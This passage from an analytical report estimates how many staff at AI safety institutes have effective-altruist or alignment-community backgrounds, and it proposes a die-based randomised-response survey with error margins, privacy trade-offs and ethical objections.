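A rough check gives similar results for the broad definition. The AI Security Institute lists seven example research areas, two of which are alignment and control. If every area had the same number of staff, and half the staff in those two areas and a tenth of the staff elsewhere had this background, the overall share would be 21%. If the fractions were four-fifths and one-fifth, it would be 37%. The real teams are certainly not all the same size, so this shows only that the range is reasonable.

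The strict figure needs one more adjustment because short biographies easily omit old jobs. If biographies reveal only 60% of the people who meet the strict definition and never wrongly add anyone, the upper figure rises from 11% to 18%. The upper figure for the broad definition doesn't need this correction, since the generous reader already counted every doubtful case.

The best available range for the technical staff is therefore about 3% to 18% under the strict definition and 13% to 44% under the broad one. These ranges aren't confidence intervals, and they depend on very few people. If one more of the ten had met each definition, the upper figures would be 28% and 50%.

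The range for all staff is lower if people in policy and operations are less likely to have such backgrounds. If the 100 or so non-technical employees are anywhere from zero to half as likely as the technical staff to have one, the share of all 200 would be about 2% to 14% under the strict definition and 7% to 33% under the broad one. This estimate is even less certain than the one for technical staff, because hardly any of the non-technical employees' careers are public.

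### An anonymous survey

The institute could replace these assumptions with evidence by asking its staff. Some might not want to answer truthfully, a problem the statistician Stanley Warner introduced a method called randomised response to address in 1965. It adds chance to the answers so that no single "yes" reveals anything for certain.

In one version, each person rolls a die privately and then answers on an unsigned form. Anyone who rolls a one ticks "yes" and anyone who rolls a six ticks "no", whatever the truth. Everyone else answers honestly. The strict question might be, "Before you joined, had you held a paid post at any organisation on this list, or publicly called yourself an effective altruist?" Another question, with a new roll, would cover the broad definition.

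A sixth of the staff should tick "yes" because of the die and two-thirds should answer honestly, so:

**estimated share = (share of "yes" answers − 1/6) ÷ 2/3**

If all 100 technical staff take part and 30 tick "yes", the die should account for about 17 of those. The remaining 13 come from the 67 or so people who answered honestly, which gives an estimate of 20%.

The privacy makes the estimate less precise. Even when everyone takes part, the number of ones and sixes will vary by chance, and this matters more in a small workforce.

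| Staff who answer (everyone takes part) | Approximate 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| 20 | ±25 points |
| 40 | ±17 points |
| 100 | ±11 points |
| 200 | ±8 points |

For the 100 technical staff, an estimate of 20% would mean a true share of roughly 9% to 31%. That range is narrower than the current one for the broad definition but wider than the one for the strict definition. The survey would still be an improvement under both definitions, because its margin comes from the known probabilities of a die roll rather than from a guess about untraced staff. At the American centre, whose budget would pay for at most about 40 people, the margin would be too wide to tell a 10% share from a 25% share.

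The die doesn't give complete privacy either. If the true share is 20%, someone who ticks "yes" has a 56% chance of having the background, up from 20% before they answered. More forced answers would protect people better but make the estimate worse. If only half the staff answered honestly and the rest gave a random "yes" or "no", the 56% would fall to 43%, but the margin of error for 100 people would rise from 11 points to 17.

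Some people will also break the rules. Someone with no tie to either community may refuse to tick "yes" after rolling a one. If a fifth of those who rolled a one did this, the estimate in the example would fall from 20% to 15%. Non-response is a bigger problem. If only 60 of the 100 staff took part and 12 of them had the background, the share among all 100 could be anywhere from 12% to 52%, even before accounting for the random error the die adds.

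An ordinary unsigned ballot would avoid the error that the die introduces. It may be the better choice for asking about past jobs, which most people don't regard as secret and colleagues often know about already. Randomised response makes more sense for asking whether people call themselves effective altruists, or in a workplace where staff fear that someone will recognise their answers. With either method, an outside statistician should collect the forms and publish results for only two groups, technical staff and everyone else, because a result for a team of six could expose individuals.

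### Objections to asking

An employer that asks about effective altruism is asking about something close to belief, and employees may not feel free to refuse. For this reason, the ICO warns public authorities against relying on staff consent unless they can show that staff gave it freely. A truly anonymous survey avoids part of the legal problem, because data-protection law doesn't cover information that nobody can link to a person. But anonymity doesn't remove the pressure to take part. Someone who hands in no form may seem to have something to hide, so the institute should let people return a blank one.

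Staff could also fairly ask why the government had singled out one movement, since nobody surveys the institute to count employees who are religious or once belonged to a political party. The best response would be to ask about careers in general, with separate counts for intelligence agencies, AI companies, universities, the civil service, and alignment or effective-altruist organisations. Those figures would also be more useful, because former employees of AI companies may have conflicts of interest too. The question about self-description has no obvious equivalent for the other groups. Leaving it out would make the survey fairer, but the survey would then miss people who meet the strict definition only through self-description.

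The hardest objection to answer is that anonymity protects individuals but not the group. If a survey found that 30% of the American centre's staff had a community background, officials hostile to effective altruism could cut its budget or stop hiring from alignment organisations without knowing anyone's name. With a margin of error of 17 points, they might be acting on a badly wrong estimate. The survey would be easier to defend in Britain, where the government has openly funded alignment research and hasn't campaigned against the movement. Even there, the institute should tell staff in advance exactly what it will publish, and abandon the survey if many of them object.
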